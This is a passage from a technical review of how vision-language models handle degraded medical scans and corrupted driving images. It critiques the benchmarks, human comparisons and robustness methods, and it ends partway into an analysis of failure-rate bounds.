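| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 58.6 | 63.0 |
| Non-experts | 67.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.0 | 48.1 | 50.7 | 57.2 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 28.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 |

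GPT-5.4 was better than the older GPT-5 at identifying a fault and its severity, but it scored 18 points lower on the yes/no questions, which are the closest to what a rejection system needs. A newer model therefore isn't necessarily better at rejecting unreadable images. Models did worst on mildly degraded images, averaging 56%, compared with 67% on severely degraded images and 72% on clean ones.

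In a separate task, models and experts describe a scan and end with a verdict of good, usable or reject, where "reject" means the scan must be repeated. An LLM judge scores the verdict from 0 to 2. Experts averaged 1.62, Gemini-2.5-Pro 1.56 and GPT-5 1.53. The models came much closer to the experts on verdicts than on the precision of their descriptions, where GPT-5 scored 1.12 and the experts 1.48. Giving GPT-5 three graded examples beforehand raised its verdict score to 1.63, which suggests that its errors came partly from misplacing the boundaries between verdicts.

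An average can't show how often a model accepted a scan that should have been rejected, which is the most serious mistake. In one published example, the experts rejected an abdominal CT scan because of metal streaks across it, and so did GPT-5. MedGemma-27B correctly described the streaks and the noise but still called the scan usable. BiMediX2-8B, another medical model, reported no significant artifacts and called the quality good.

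MedQ-Bench gives each image a single verdict, but streaks in a scan might hide the bladder and leave the liver clear. A system that used these verdicts to reject scans would reject some that still showed what the doctor needed to see. Liu, Ning and colleagues considered each question separately in MedQ-Deg, but only to remove the image-question pairs in which damage had destroyed the evidence. Their benchmark therefore can't test whether a model would reject such pairs.

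Models can also rate a damaged image as better than the original. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, InternVL models gave some mammograms higher quality scores with impulse noise (scattered black and white dots) than without it. White dots can resemble the tiny calcium deposits that radiologists look for on a mammogram, so the models may have taken them for detail.

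### How well people agree

All these measures depend on someone knowing which images are unreadable. Suppose two radiologists each reject 20 of 100 scans but agree on only 15 of them. The first has a detection rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of 6% when judged against the second. A model with the same figures would perform as well as a radiologist, even though it seems to miss a quarter of the unreadable scans.

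MedQ-Bench doesn't show how large this disagreement is. Three specialists labelled the images independently, discussed their disagreements, including where "usable" ends and "reject" begins, and settled the rest by majority vote. The paper reports high kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.77 to 0.99, but these measure agreement between human specialists and the LLM judge, not how often people agree that a scan is nondiagnostic. Experts scored 82.5% on the perception questions, a rough hint that even trained readers often depart from the agreed answer.

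### When abstaining is one of the options

Some tests include abstention as an answer option, which makes it easy to count. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) told three models to choose it whenever they couldn't answer with confidence. On clean images, MedGemma abstained on 2.9% of retinal photographs, 0.1% of radiology questions and no skin lesions. Ovis, a general-purpose model, abstained on every retinal photograph and 98.6% of radiology questions, but on no skin lesions.

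Ovis would have a perfect detection rate on damaged retinal photographs but would be useless. The abstention option always had the same letter within each dataset, so Ovis's answers may reflect a bias towards certain letters more than the content of the images. Shuffling the options would show whether they do.

Hao and Floresca then took cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, and added noise or blur in steps until the image was black. They looked for the first step at which the share of confident correct answers fell to or below the accuracy of always naming the most common class. At that step, MedGemma was still answering between 16% and 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the kind of damage. Because the step is based on an average over many images, some individual images may still have been readable, and answering questions about those would have been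 reasonable.

A classifier trained on MedGemma's internal activations could predict whether the model would answer or abstain, with an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.994. The classifier learned to predict what MedGemma would do, including when MedGemma was wrong to answer, so this result doesn't mean that the model contains a reliable signal of unreadable images.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) let models abstain by choosing "none of the above". When the mammogram was blank, missing or replaced by an unrelated photograph, InternVL and Qwen chose that option for 75% to 100% of questions about BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating suspicion of breast cancer. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photograph. MedGemma never chose it for these questions, although a MedGemma model had flagged 78% of the ungradable eye photographs when it could answer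 in its own words.

Free-text answers avoid the problem of option letters but require deciding which replies count as abstentions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) searches replies for phrases such as "cannot see", "unable to assess" and "please provide". If a match is enough, "I cannot see a fracture" counts as an abstention, although it is an ordinary answer. "The X-ray is too blurred to interpret" contains none of these phrases and would be missed.

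## Comparison with specialist networks and human experts

A VLM that loses accuracy in fog could still be the best choice if a specialist network (one built for a single task, such as detecting objects in 3D) or a person would lose more. A fair comparison requires giving them all the same corrupted images, questions and extra information, and scoring their answers by the same rule. The extra information is easy to overlook, but a planner that receives the car's recent speed along with a fogged image can often just continue the current path, while one that receives only the image has to find the road. Each driving comparison below fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

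### DriveBench's human trial

Xie and colleagues had people answer DriveBench's multiple-choice questions about perception and behaviour. They sampled 15 of the 200 keyframes, apparently drawing a new sample for each condition, and made used frames less likely to be picked again so that people would rarely see the same scene twice. Like the models, people saw a single camera's image if the question needed only one. The researchers don't state how many people took part and collected no demographic data, so we don't know whether the participants were experienced drivers.

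The table gives accuracy on the perception questions, in percent. The averages are calculated from the 15 separate results.

| Condition | People (right out of 15) | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.3 (14) | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Snow | 80.0 (12) | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Motion blur | 80.0 (12) | 57.5 | 59.0 |
| Bit error | 60.0 (9) | 51.0 | 55.5 |
| Dark | 53.3 (8) | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Zoom blur | 40.0 (6) | 52.0 | 55.5 |
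| Fog | 33.3 (5) | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 60.9 | 56.7 | 55.7 |

People lost 32 points on average and GPT-4o about two, although people still scored slightly higher on the damaged frames. These figures are rough because each condition had only 15 questions. The 95% confidence interval for people's accuracy runs from about 70% to 99% on clean frames and from 15% to 58% in fog. If all the answers are treated as independent, the interval for their average loss is about 8 to 41 points. So people almost certainly got worse, but the two extra mistakes in snow are too few to show that snow had an effect. Each condition also used a different sample of frames, so some conditions may have had harder frames than others.

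The choice of questions also affects the 34-point gap on clean frames. Removing confusing cases raises the human score, and favouring questions that GPT-4o could interpret raises GPT-4o's. But according to the January 2025 preprint, the researchers also kept some questions that people could answer and GPT-4o couldn't.

The main paper reports people's results mostly as context-based scores, which are marks out of 100 from the LLM judge. By this measure, people fell from 47.67 to 38.32 on perception and from 69.51 to 54.09 on behaviour. They scored only 47.67 on perception despite being right 93.3% of the time, evidently because they picked an option without explaining it. The judge gives 50 points for the correct choice and none for a missing explanation, so 93.3% accuracy alone would earn about 46.7. The models had to explain their choices, which is how InternVL2 could score 46.6, almost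 the same as people, with an accuracy of only 56.5%.

Another mismatch in the main table is that each model's perception score averages multiple-choice and open questions, while people answered only the multiple-choice ones. The table lists GPT-4o at 35.37, but it scored 41.87 on the multiple-choice questions alone.

Some of the human scores are also inconsistent. The 15 perception scores in the supplement average 32.4, not 38.32, which would make the loss 15 points instead of nine. For behaviour on clean frames, the supplement gives a score of 65.00 and an accuracy of 66.7%, while the main paper gives 69.51 and 69.5%. No number of correct answers out of 15 comes to 69.5%. The supplement's accuracies seem the safest to use, and on behaviour they fall from 66.7% to an average of 54.7%.

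### Why the better reader can lose more

Suppose a person can tell what the vehicle is doing in 90 of 100 clear frames and guesses among three options for the other ten. She gets about 93 right. In heavy fog she can tell in only 40 frames and guesses about 20 of the other 60 correctly, so she gets about 60 right. If the vehicle is going ahead in half the frames, a model that always answers "going ahead", as LLaVA-1.5 did, gets 50 right in both conditions.

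The human reader's accuracy fell by 33 points in the fog while the model's did not fall, but she still identified 40 vehicles in the fog and the model identified none. Corruption can reduce only the accuracy that comes from using the image. On clear frames, people scored about 43 points above a baseline that always gives the same answer, while the best VLM in DriveBench scored 10 points above it.

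Part of the human loss may come from not knowing which answers were common, rather than from eyesight. If the person in the example knew that half the answers were "going ahead", she could give that answer whenever she couldn't see, and would get 70 right in fog instead of 60. The participants scored 33% in fog, which is what random guessing would give and well below the 50% that always answering "going ahead" scores on the full set.

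Xie and colleagues didn't test people on black frames, so nobody knows how well people would do from the camera name and coordinates alone. A human score on black frames would allow a direct comparison of how much people and models gain from the image.

### Language-based planners and other planners

Answering questions tests driving only indirectly. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that plan a path. Its benchmark, RoboDriveBench, applies six kinds of sensor damage, each at three strengths, to nuScenes validation frames. UniAD and VAD plan from camera images without a language model. The language-based planners are DriveVLM, OpenEMMA and the paper's own RoboDriveVLM.

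The measures start from two ordinary ones. Trajectory error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the car really took, over three seconds. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that would hit something. Language models sometimes write something that isn't a path at all, and the ordinary measures leave those cases out, so Liao and colleagues add a penalty:

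- MCL2 = (trajectory error with damage ÷ clean trajectory error) × (1 + invalid outputs ÷ all outputs)
- MCC = (collision rate with damage ÷ clean collision rate) × (1 + invalid outputs ÷ all outputs)

A result of 100% means the corruption changed nothing. A planner gets 150% if its errors grow by half, or if it drives as well as before but produces no path for half the frames.

Liao and colleagues conclude that language-based planners are more robust to most sensor damage. They cite UniAD's MCC, which reached 908%, while those of the language-based planners stayed below 200%. The table gives the collision rates, in percent, from which those ratios are calculated.

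| Planner | Clean | Dark | Brightness | Snow | Fog | Rain | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

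In the dark, UniAD has the worst MCC of the five, 269%, and OpenEMMA has the best, 96%. Yet UniAD would collide less often than OpenEMMA. OpenEMMA's ratio is low because it already collides so often on clean images, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

The 908% ratio is also based on very few collisions. UniAD's clean collision rate of 0.13% is about seven of the 5,689 frames, and three more collisions on clean data would have lowered the ratio to about 650%. UniAD's collision rate under motion damage, 1.18%, is the same number as its trajectory error in metres under that damage, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

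VAD had fewer collisions than DriveVLM in darkness, brightness and fog, but more in snow, rain and motion. The pattern was similar for trajectory error, which grew by 3% to 7% for VAD and by 16% to 23% for DriveVLM in darkness, brightness and fog.

The best evidence that language-based planners can do well on damaged images is the camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM, which had fewer collisions than UniAD and VAD under every kind of damage. However, it is one model, tested by its own developers, so the result doesn't show that such planners generally do well.

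The planners also received different information. DriveVLM gets the car's positions over the past two seconds, and OpenEMMA gets five seconds of speed and curvature. The image damage doesn't affect either of these inputs. A car that has been travelling straight at 10 metres per second will probably be 30 metres further on in three seconds, whatever the camera shows. OpenEMMA's trajectory error was between 1.08 and 1.10 metres under all six kinds of damage, compared with 0.95 metres on clean images. The similar errors across kinds of damage suggest that OpenEMMA relies heavily on the motion history. Testing it with black images and an intact motion history would show how much it does.

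Liao and colleagues rebuilt both planners on the same VLM, LLaVA-Interleave, and trained them on nuScenes, partly because DriveVLM's code and some of its training data aren't public. This makes the planning methods easier to compare, but the results may not hold for the original systems.

The full version of RoboDriveVLM adds lidar and radar, so its even lower collision rates, between 0.16% and 0.25%, partly reflect the extra sensors. It did worst in the dark, where its trajectory error was 0.40 metres at the middle severity and 0.91 metres at the highest. The benchmark left the lidar data unchanged in these tests, so the model evidently still depended on its cameras.

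Unlike UniAD and VAD, language-based planners also read a text prompt, so corrupted text can make their planning worse. Random character errors in the prompt raised DriveVLM's trajectory error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres.

### Detectors that find objects in 3D

Specialist detectors do lose a lot on damaged images. Xie and colleagues report results for two of them, BEVFormer and DETR3D, which locate objects around the car from its six cameras. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines two things:

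- NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over five kinds of error] ÷ 10

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector finds objects without reporting false ones. The five errors concern the position, size, orientation, speed and state of the objects it found, and each is capped at 1. The table gives both scores out of 100, measured without repairing the images.

| Condition | BEVFormer, NDS | BEVFormer, mAP | DETR3D, NDS | DETR3D, mAP |
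|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.7 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Brightness | 41.7 | 33.1 | 41.8 | 32.3 |
| Fog | 40.6 | 31.6 | 40.5 | 30.5 |
| Colour quantization | 36.4 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 23.1 |
| Dark | 25.3 | 14.1 | 28.9 | 15.7 |
| Motion blur | 22.9 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 9.0 |
| Snow | 16.9 | 6.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 |

Averaged over the six kinds of damage, BEVFormer's NDS fell from 51.71 to 30.64 and DETR3D's from 43.41 to 30.76, so the two perform about equally well on damaged images. DETR3D kept 71% of its clean score and BEVFormer 59%, but DETR3D looks more robust by this measure only because its clean score was eight points lower.

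NDS also understates the harm in the worst conditions. Snow reduced BEVFormer's mAP by 85% but its NDS by only 67%. About three of its remaining 16.9 NDS points came from finding objects. The rest came from measuring the few objects it did find, which does not make up for the ones it missed.

BEVFormer's 30.64 and GPT-4o's 56.7% on corrupted frames are not comparable because they measure different tasks. A detector like BEVFormer has to find every object and place it in space, and it scores zero if it reports nothing. A VLM in DriveBench is given the object's location and only has to pick one of three movements, so it can score well above zero without using the image.

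Comparing the losses doesn't show which model is more robust either. BEVFormer lost 41% of its score under corruption and GPT-4o lost 4%, but GPT-4o did just as well on black frames, so corrupting the images could hardly have lowered its score. The detectors were also tested on nuScenes validation scenes, whereas DriveBench took its keyframes from the training set.

People and detectors seem to struggle with different kinds of corruption. Fog was among the least harmful conditions for both detectors but the most harmful for people. In snow, the detectors found almost nothing, while people still gave 12 correct answers out of 15. The two tests may have used different strengths of fog and snow, and 15 answers is a small sample. Still, how hard an image is for people may be a poor predictor of how hard it is for a network.

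A shared task would be easy to set up. The detectors already estimate each object's orientation and speed, so a simple rule could turn their output at successive moments into "going ahead", "turning left" or "turning right". The VLM would need the same sequence of images. Testers could then score detectors, VLMs and people on the same questions, using frames that none of the networks had trained on.

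### Doctors, medical networks and VLMs

Some of the medical studies described earlier allow a partial comparison. R2GenGPT, a specialized report generator, and GPT-5.2 both read the poor-quality chest X-rays collected by Zhu and colleagues. R2GenGPT's lead in precision was 12 points on standard X-rays and 11 on severely poor ones, while its lead in recall rose from five points to between six and seven. Changes this small could be noise, so they don't show that poor images hurt one model more than the other. However, R2GenGPT also contains a language model, so this compares a specialized VLM with a general one.

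Cheng and colleagues tested VLMs and BiomedCLIP on the same corrupted scans, but BiomedCLIP is not a classifier built for one diagnosis. In the tuberculosis study by Codlin and colleagues, the specialist network outperformed human readers. The result is convincing because the network was given phone photographs, which put it at a disadvantage, but the study included no VLM.

In MedQ-Bench, experts, untrained people and VLMs judged the same images, many of them degraded, and the experts did best. But the questions were about image quality, not disease. Liu and colleagues found that medical VLMs were weak mainly at noticing basic faults and judging quality reliably, while models trained to rate the quality of ordinary pictures had trouble describing medical ones. Doctors who read scans all day learn about disease and image quality together, but a medical VLM's knowledge of disease doesn't imply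 that it can recognize a bad scan as a doctor would.

Other comparisons with people in the earlier sections used clean images, so they can't show whether people or models would do better on a blurred scan. In one of them, medical students identified rare anatomy better than VLMs did. A model may outperform radiologists even without an image, as the text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions did.

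A better study would have radiologists, a specialist classifier and a VLM read a clean and a damaged version of each scan. The two models could read both versions back to back, but a radiologist might remember the first. So half of the radiologists could start with the clean version and half with the damaged one, with several weeks between the two readings.

Suppose a study asks radiologists and a VLM yes/no questions about 200 scans, half of them abnormal. Image corruption lowers the radiologists' accuracy from 90% to 80% and the VLM's from 60% to 54%. The radiologists' loss is four points larger, but if each loss has a standard error of 2.5 points, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 11, which is too wide to show who lost more. With 1,000 scans, the interval would be about 1 to 7, which would be evidence that the VLM lost less. However, the VLM would have lost 60%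 of its lead over guessing, compared with 25% for the radiologists.

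## Methods for reducing errors on degraded images

Methods can change the image before the model receives it, the model's weights, or the calculation that produces the answer. None of them can recover what the camera or scanner failed to record. They help when the damaged image still contains the answer in a form the model can't use. For example, a network could read tilted ECG photographs once researchers had straightened them. If the image no longer contains the answer, the model should abstain. DriveAnswer's fine-tuning and prompts that allow for a warning both encourage this.

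Some methods are designed to handle particular kinds of image corruption. Images from cars and hospitals will eventually have other kinds, so each method needs to be tested on corruption it wasn't designed for.

### Choosing a repair tool

After their DriveBench results, Xie and colleagues proposed Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU), in which a VLM decides how to clean up camera images for a specialist detector. It has four steps:

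1. Developers train a separate restoration network for each kind of corruption.
2. On the road, a VLM (InternVL2 in their test) names the corruption in the images.
3. The matching network restores the images.
4. A 3D object detector, which needs no retraining, processes the restored images.

The VLM has to run again only when conditions change, since fog lasts much longer than one frame. The restoration network still has to process every frame.

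The table gives the nuScenes detection score (NDS), averaged over six corruptions. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, with RAU | Relative gain | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 51.71 | 30.64 | 35.44 | 15.7% | 23% |
| DETR3D | 43.41 | 30.76 | 34.12 | 10.9% | 27% |

(The paper's text lists 10.9% for BEVFormer and 15.6% for DETR3D, but these figures seem to be swapped.) Mean average precision also rose, from 20.13 to 25.07 for BEVFormer and from 19.26 to 22.72 for DETR3D, so the detectors got better at finding objects, although about three quarters of the performance loss caused by corruption remained.

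Choosing the wrong tool may explain some of that. In DriveBench, InternVL2 correctly identified 60% of the weather and lighting corruptions, 68% of the motion blurs and 30% of the transmission errors. The RAU test used four corruptions from the first group and one from each of the others. At those rates, the VLM would choose the right tool 56% of the time, though it may do better with fewer options. Running RAU with the correct tool always selected would separate errors in identifying the corruption from the limits of the restoration networks.

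The results table also has no score for clean frames passed through RAU. A VLM biased toward detecting damage could trigger a repair that the image doesn't need.

Each of the six corruptions had its own restoration network. If water splashed on the lens, RAU would have to leave the image unrestored or use a network trained for another corruption. Testing RAU on fog without its fog network would show how much harm a missing network does. Xie and colleagues point out that developers can add a network later without retraining the detector, but developers must first know which corruption to train it for.

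### Detail that was never recorded

A restoration network learns from pairs of damaged and clean images to predict the clean image from the damaged one. Often several clean images could have produced the same damaged image.

Suppose a blurred patch of an X-ray could show either an intact rib or one with a hairline crack, and 10% of the training images that look like this after blurring had a crack. A restoration network trained to minimize the squared error of each pixel does best by averaging the possibilities, so it shows the crack at a tenth of its real contrast. A network trained for realism instead produces a sharp image of one possibility, usually the intact rib, so a patient with a crack will usually get an image that doesn't show it.

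The same network could also add a crack that isn't there. If 60% of the similar training patches came from broken ribs, perhaps because the hospital mostly X-rays injured people, the most likely restoration would show a crack in every such patient, including the 40% without one.

Detail guessed during restoration resembles a guess from the language prior, except that it appears in the image, where a doctor would take it for evidence. With the original blur, she could at least see that the image was poor. A VLM that would have rejected the blurred image might also accept the restored one and answer confidently. Restoration can erase real findings too. Impulse noise adds white dots to a mammogram, and a filter that removes them might also remove tiny calcium deposits.

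In driving, mean average precision gives some protection against invented objects, because false detections lower it. Medical restoration needs a similar check. Testers could degrade scans with known findings, restore them, and count the findings that appear or disappear. Structural similarity to the original isn't enough, since losing a small tumour barely lowers it. The example above shows why restoration can invent findings, but only such counts can measure how often it does. The two medical methods below don't produce restored images, so they provide no such counts.

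### Fine-tuning on clean medical images

Imam and colleagues adapted BiomedCLIP into RobustMedCLIP using only clean, labelled images of the five types in their benchmark. Like BiomedCLIP, RobustMedCLIP can't write answers to questions.

The training uses LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a larger weight matrix:

- new weights = W + A × B

In an encoder of this size, W has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, while A and B together have about 25,000 with the setting Imam and colleagues used. Training changed about 1% of the 87 million parameters and took 1.6 hours in the blood-cell test. The main version used 10% of the training images, or about 1,200 blood-cell images and 9,200 OCT scans. Imam and colleagues call the method "few-shot", though the term usually means a handful of examples.

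The table gives accuracy in percent on clean images, then averaged over all corruptions.

| Images (classes) | BiomedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8) | 8.6 → 8.3 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Mammograms (2) | 46.9 → 48.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |
| Chest X-rays (3) | 37.5 → 38.0 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Retinal photographs (2) | 20.9 → 21.0 | 79.4 → 71.6 |
| Retinal OCT (4) | 20.7 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 48.2 |

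RobustMedCLIP was much more accurate than BiomedCLIP on blood cells, chest X-rays and OCT scans, even when the images were corrupted. Corruption reduced its accuracy far more, because it had learned the task, while BiomedCLIP's accuracy was already low on clean images. RobustMedCLIP is still the better choice for a hospital, since accuracy on corrupted images matters more than the size of the drop.

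The other two results, on mammograms and retinal photographs, are much weaker than they look. UniMedCLIP, another model in the test, scored exactly 39.57% on mammograms under every corruption, evidently because it always chose the same class. Always choosing the other class would score 60.43%, and RobustMedCLIP got only one more of the 326 clean images right than that. On retinal photographs, always giving the same answer would score 79.1%, and the original CLIP scored 78.8% on corrupted images, while RobustMedCLIP scored 71.6%.

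None of the seven corruptions appeared in RobustMedCLIP's training data. Its accuracy varied widely between them. On blood-cell images, it scored 67.6% when the brightness changed but only 19.1% under impulse noise, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. More clean training data didn't always improve accuracy on corrupted images. Training on 10% of the blood-cell images instead of 7% raised clean accuracy from 73.3% to 80.1%, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 44.8% to 42.7%.

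### Adapting a planner to current conditions

Liao and colleagues also developed a way for their planner, RoboDriveVLM, to adjust its weights to the conditions it meets, called test-time adaptation, which needs no labelled data. The procedure is:

1. Draw 32 unlabelled samples from the test data.
2. For each one, have the model plan a path from the cameras alone, from lidar alone and from all sensors together.
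3. Multiply the probabilities of the words and numbers in each output, and treat the most probable output as correct.
4. Update the weights to make that output more likely.

Ideally, whichever sensor still works well will produce the most confident plan, which can then be used as a training signal for the plans from the other sensors. The table compares the full model before and after adaptation.

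| Condition | Collision rate (%) | Path error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| Dark | 0.25 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Brightness | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Snow | 0.17 → 0.13 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Fog | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.41 → 0.44 |
| Rain | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Motion | 0.16 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.42 |

Collisions fell very slightly under all six kinds of damage. In snow, there were about two fewer in 5,689 frames. Path error got slightly worse in every condition except darkness, the only one in which Liao and colleagues left the lidar data undamaged. This fits the idea that a working sensor can correct a failing one, and suggests that there is less to gain when both are damaged.

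Using a model's confidence to choose what it should learn is risky. Under glare, some VLMs were wrong more often but stayed about as confident. If a planner confidently predicts "straight ahead" from a useless image because most cars go straight, adaptation will strengthen that tendency. Liao and colleagues reject some earlier adaptation methods because a language model's confidence is inherently high and depends on the length of its output, but their own product of probabilities has the same weaknesses.

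Unlike RAU, this method doesn't require predicting the damage. It even helped when words were missing from the text prompt, cutting path error from 1.35 to 0.67 metres. But a car would have to collect samples and update a large model 32 times before it benefited, and a car entering a fog bank may not have time. Liao and colleagues did the updates offline. They also don't show how a model adapted to fog drives after the fog clears, unless the unchanged scores on clean data come from such a model.

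### Correcting vectors inside the encoder

"Perceive and Calibrate", by Xu and colleagues, corrects the vectors that the encoder computes without changing the model's weights. The method uses 100 pairs of scans, each a clean image and a damaged copy. For each kind of scan and artifact, it sorts the vectors at every encoder layer into eight clusters. It then finds the main direction from the damaged vectors in each cluster to their clean counterparts.

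When a new scan arrives, each layer votes for the cluster nearest to its own vector, and the majority decides what kind of scan it is and which artifact it has. If the vote says "clean", nothing changes. Otherwise the program corrects the vector at each layer:

- corrected vector = original vector + 0.05 × direction from damaged to clean

The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on closed-ended SLAKE questions, in percent.

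| Artifact | Clean | Damaged | Damaged, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, motion | 77.1 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| MRI, aliasing | 77.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| MRI, banding | 77.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| CT, sparse view | 73.5 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| CT, low dose | 73.5 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| X-ray, movement | 88.9 | 80.6 | 87.5 |

The correction improved accuracy in every case, but the test was small. The X-ray percentages are consistent with a set of 72 questions, so the seven-point gain would be only five more correct answers. On the larger OmniMed set, the gains ranged from 1.0 point for sparse-view CT to 4.3 points for MRI aliasing.

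Two methods that only change the prompt scored slightly higher than the vector correction on the CT artifacts, one reaching 69.7% on low-dose scans and the other 63.6% on sparse-view scans. But their results were less consistent. Both made the X-ray results worse, and one lowered X-ray accuracy from 80.6% to 63.9%.

The correction also depends on choosing the number of clusters well. On low-dose CT, accuracy fell to 61.4% with one cluster and 62.9% with four, both lower than with no correction. Xu and colleagues chose eight, which gave the best scores on open-ended questions. They apparently made this choice using the same questions as in their main results, so the gains on new questions may be smaller.

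Xu and colleagues tested the method only on the six artifacts they had prepared it for. Metal streaks on a CT scan have no cluster, so the program would have to classify the scan as clean, low-dose or sparse-view. The wrong choice would shift the scan's vectors in a direction meant for another fault. Preparing a new cluster requires clean and damaged versions of the same scans, which are easy to simulate but hard to collect from real patients. The method also needs access to the encoder's layers, so a hospital that uses a closed model over the internet can't apply it.

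### Strengthening the relevant parts of the image

Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA) strengthens the image regions relevant to a question. It finds them using the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes, and requires no assumption about the kind of damage. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tests VEA on the five models and four corruptions described earlier. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

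| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | NuScenes-QA-mini, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.2 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +5.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.5 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −2.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | +7.4 | +6.7 | +8.0 | +3.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

On NuScenes-QA-mini, VEA worked for Qwen as a robustness method should. It recovered about two fifths of the 12.6 points of accuracy Qwen had lost to glare and hardly changed Qwen's accuracy on clean images. With VEA, LLaVA-OneVision lost accuracy on the same questions, both on clean images and under all four corruptions.

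Alpamayo gained the most from VEA, but it didn't become more robust to glare. Its accuracy on NuScenes-QA-mini rose from 50.0% to 58.0% on clean images and from 45.1% to 48.3% under glare, so the loss from glare grew from about five points to nearly ten. On DrivingVQA, its confidence became less reliable as its accuracy rose, which would make it harder to tell when a car should ignore its answers.

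The DrivingVQA gains may not all come from VEA. Mammen and colleagues list a limit of 128 tokens for DrivingVQA replies, but 512 for the VEA run. If the runs without VEA kept the lower limit, it may have cut off some replies before they reached an answer. The NuScenes-QA-mini results don't seem to have this problem.

On STRIDE-QA Bench, which tests distance and direction, VEA lowered Alpamayo's clean accuracy from 9.5% to 5.4%. Mammen and colleagues attribute the drop to VEA strengthening parts of an image without adding information about movement over time. That can't be the whole reason, because VEA raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.0 points on the same clean questions and by 8.6 points under glare. Alpamayo also used a separate implementation of VEA, which may have behaved differently.

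VEA usually added less than a second to the time a model took to answer each question, but on STRIDE-QA Bench it added about 1.3 seconds for Qwen and three seconds for DriveFusionQA. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds.

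## From a benchmark score to a deployed system

Three extra seconds per answer cost a model no points on a benchmark, but on the road they could cause a crash. A benchmark score describes answers to a fixed set of questions, while a safety claim is about what happens to people. To get from one to the other, we need to know whether the simulated damage resembles the real thing, how often each kind occurs, what each error leads to, and how many errors the rest of the system catches. The last three combine with the error rate in a sum over all conditions:

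- expected harm per decision = sum of (share of decisions made in that condition × error rate in that condition × share of errors that nothing catches × average harm of an uncaught error)

Benchmarks provide only an error rate, usually for simulated corruption, which may be milder than real corruption. Artificial fog, for example, seems to be milder than real fog.

### Weighting errors by how often each condition occurs

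The table applies the first two factors to Qwen3.5-9B, using its error rates on NuScenes-QA-mini from *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. The shares of driving time are invented, because the real ones depend on where and when a car drives.

| Condition | Error rate (%) | Share of driving (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 57.9 | 90 | 52.1 |
| Glare | 70.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
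| Fog | 59.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Motion blur | 58.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Lens occlusion | 59.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| All driving | | 100 | 58.6 |

The weighted error rate is only 0.7 points above the rate for clear driving. A plain average of the five error rates would be 61.1%, which overstates the effect of damage for this car. But for a commuter who drives into a low sun 30% of the time, with the extra time taken from clear driving, the weighted rate is 61.7%.

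The weight given to each condition can also change which model is better. DriveFusionQA-4B made more errors than Qwen on clear images (64.7%) but fewer under glare (63.6%). If a car drove only in clear conditions and glare, Qwen would make fewer errors overall as long as glare made up less than about half of the driving.

These figures are not crash rates, because some errors, such as a wrong count of parked cars, may not matter. Suppose an error in glare is 20 times as likely to cause a crash as an error in any other condition, perhaps because the sun dazzles the driver too. Glare would then account for 56% of the crash risk, despite making up only 5% of the driving. A small condition-weighted loss is therefore reassuring only if errors in rare conditions aren't much more dangerous than errors in common ones.

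### What 200 tests without a failure show

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures that a test was too small to find. If a system fails with probability p each time, its chance of passing 200 independent tests in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The largest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

- (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

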